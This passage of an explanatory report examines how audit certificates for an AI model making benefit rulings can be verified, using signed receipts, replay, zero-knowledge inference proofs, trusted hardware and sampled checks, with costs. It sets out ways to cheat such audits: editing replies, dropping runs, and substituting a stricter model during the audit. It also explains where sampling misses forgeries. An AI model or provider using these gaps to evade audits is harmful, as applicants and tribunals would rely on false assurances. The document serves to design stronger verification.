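The income claim passes narrowly. If the model had approved 3 of the 20 probes at 26,000 instead of 2, the lower limit would have been 19 points and the checker would have rejected the claim. Suppose the model really did approve 3, and the auditor wants to hide it.

If the auditor changes "eligible" to "not eligible" in one of the three approvals, the reply no longer matches the hash in its receipt, so step 1 fails. The auditor can recalculate the hash but can't sign the new one without the provider's secret key. If the certificate contained only the auditor's own list of hashes, with no evidence of origin, the auditor could update the list and the edit would go undetected.

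**Dropping a run.** The auditor deletes one approval, which leaves 19 income probes where the registration requires 20. The auditor then orders a replacement, which ends in a refusal. The certificate now has the right number of runs, but it accounts for only 223 of the log's 224 entries, so step 3 fails. Calling the deleted run a pilot wouldn't help, because it used a registered seed. If the certificate didn't have to account for excluded runs, the checker would see 20 genuine, signed replies and accept them.

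**Substituting the model.** In this case, the provider cheats by using a model that approves almost everybody for real applicants and a more careful one for the audit. The weights listed in the audit receipts differ from those in the receipt of 3 March, so step 5 fails. If the model identity field contained only a product name, the certificate would pass because every receipt would be valid, even though the audit tested the wrong model.

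A provider could also use the right weights with different standing instructions or less reasoning effort. Song lists both among the likely cheats. Neither would change the model's identity, so the checker has to compare the settings too.

A dishonest provider could defeat all of these checks by signing false receipts. It could sign the auditor's edited reply, leave the deleted run out of the log, or name the wrong weights. To catch false replies or false weights, the verifier needs stronger evidence than a signature for at least some of the runs. That evidence still wouldn't reveal a run the provider left out of the log.

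### The price of the runs and the proofs

The cost depends mostly on how much the model writes. Suppose a short run has 200 input tokens and 100 output tokens, and a long run, with a model that reasons at length, has 2,000 input tokens and 18,000 output tokens.

Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists the company's most capable generally available model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $2 and $10 for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol.

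| | 220 short runs | 220 long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 66,000 | 4.4 million |
| Price with Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $1.23 | $162 |
| Price with GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.31 | $40 |
| Time to prove every run at 86 tokens a minute | 13 hours | 36 days |

Model calls for short runs are cheap, so an auditor has little reason to stop at 20 runs of each kind. Using 100 of each would cost about $6 with the more expensive models and, if the observed rates stayed the same, would raise the lower limit from 24 to 58 points. Checking the finished records costs even less, because anyone can recompute Nakamura's verdicts with Python and one free mathematical library.

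The proving time is much less certain. Gailly and colleagues reported the rate of 86 tokens a minute for DeepProve with Gemma 3. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* identifies the model as the 270-million-parameter version, the smallest in the family, and the rate as the peak on the faster of two machines. At the slowest speed in that paper's table, 0.94 seconds per token, the short runs would take 17 hours.

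The figure of 36 days also depends on the assumption that proving time rises in proportion to the length of the text. Long texts may also need more memory than the machine has. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that DeepProve, run with a graphics chip, used 60 GB of main memory for 64 tokens and 260 GB for 1,024. A run of 20,000 tokens is about 20 times as long as the 1,024-token run.

Newer systems are much faster, at least on paper:

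| System and model | Reported speed | Time for 66,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProve, Gemma 3 270M | 86 tokens a minute | 13 hours |
| zkAgent, GPT-2 | 0.30 seconds per token | 5.5 hours |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 25 minutes |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 111 tokens a second | 10 minutes |

At the other extreme, noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a preprint that gives 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on one processor core. At that speed, the short runs would take 115 days. noze adds that the preprint doesn't describe its experimental setup.

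*Sable* reports a cost of 6.4 cents for its 4,096-token proof. If short runs could share proofs that efficiently, proving all 220 would cost about a dollar, roughly the same as the model calls. Proving the long runs would take about 30 hours and cost $74 at the speed Sable achieved on 16,384 tokens, the longest text it was tested on.

However, these proofs don't keep the weights secret. Sable's developer estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, or about 90 certificates of this size if each run had its own proof. A 4,096-token proof takes up 134.8 MiB, so 220 of them would fill about 29 GiB and take one processor core 70 minutes to check.

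Like DeepProve, Sable proves a version of the model rounded to whole numbers. On ordinary text, the rounded model's most probable next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, so the differences may rarely change a ruling.

Anthropic's FlashProve keeps the weights secret. It works on blocks of 1,024 tokens, so 220 short runs would take about 34 minutes if each needed its own block. By default, each proof checks only the most probable token to follow the block. If the model always picks the most probable token, the auditor could end the block just before the ruling and prove the word that states it. The proof would show that the model produces this ruling when given the file and the saved reasoning, but not that the model wrote that reasoning. FlashProve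 also doesn't check random choices, so it couldn't fully cover the runs in this certificate.

### Checking only some of the runs

A verifier can save time by asking for proofs of only a few runs, chosen at random after the auditor has handed over the records. If a share p of the runs are forged, k checks miss every forgery with probability (1 − p)^k, as with replays. With 10% forged, 29 checks miss every forgery with probability 0.9^29 ≈ 0.05. At 86 tokens a minute, proving 29 short runs takes 1.7 hours instead of 13, and proving 29 long runs takes 4.7 days instead of 36.

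That works well against a large fraud. If a model approved 19 of the 20 files at 26,000, the auditor would have to forge 17 refusals. A verifier who picked three of those 20 runs would have a 1 in 1,140 chance of missing every forgery. A verifier who picked 29 runs from all 220 would miss every forgery about 8% of the time, because most of the runs checked would have nothing to do with income.

In this certificate, one forged reply can turn a failing claim into a passing one. Checking 29 of the 220 runs would find a single forgery only 13% of the time. The verifier should therefore ask for proofs of all 60 runs that bear on income: the originals, the probes and the control probes. This takes 3.5 hours for short runs and 9.7 days for long ones. The auditor could also collect more runs, so that the claim no longer depends on one reply and a missed forgery matters less.

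Song applies the same formula within a single reply, by proving a random sample of the calculations and of the generated tokens. The number of samples depends on how much cheating the verifier will tolerate:

| Share of bad calculations or tokens that a provider can't safely exceed | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 315 |
| 30% | 615 |
| 20% | 981 |
| 10% | 2,073 |

Song set the default at 50% because common ways of saving money, such as switching to a cheaper model, affect most of the calculation. Song states that the system doesn't protect against small changes to the output. A benefit ruling may depend on one word in a hundred, so a provider could change "eligible" and stay far below any of these limits. For this use, the system would have to check the ruling itself every time.

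### Cheaper and dearer certificates

The evidence of origin accounts for most of the difference in cost between certificates:

| Evidence for all 220 runs | Extra computing | What stays on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed log | Almost none | The provider |
| Replay | Between 1% and about a third of the original runs | That the verifier's copy is the model in use, and that small mismatches are innocent |
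| Trusted hardware | Little, because the model runs as usual | The chip's maker, and the chip's resistance to attack |
| Full proof | From minutes to days, depending on the system | The cryptography, and the formal description of the model |

A signed log is enough if the tribunal suspects only the auditor. If the office runs an open-weight model, replay is the natural choice, since the tribunal's expert can download the same weights. An ordinary customer of a closed model lacks the weights, the standing instructions and the seed, but the tribunal could delegate the replay to several outside parties who have them. VeriLLM, whose overhead Wang and colleagues estimate at about 1%, needs at least one of its verifiers to be honest.

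For a closed model, trusted hardware is probably the most practical option today. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that runs a whole benchmark inside protected hardware. It keeps the model and the test questions confidential, even if the provider and the auditor don't trust each other. An auditor could run the 220 files the same way without showing the provider the probes in advance. But the method works only on chips with this protection, and Song notes that it doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

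Full proofs require the least trust in the provider, but the office doesn't have to buy them for every ruling. The provider could routinely issue signed receipts and keep the weights, seeds and inputs. If an applicant appealed, the provider could then prove the original ruling and the 60 runs behind the claim about income. The receipts would already commit the provider to specific replies and weights, so it couldn't choose more convenient ones after learning of the appeal. This works only if the proof system can exactly reproduce the model in daily use. The office would have to ensure this before the first ruling.
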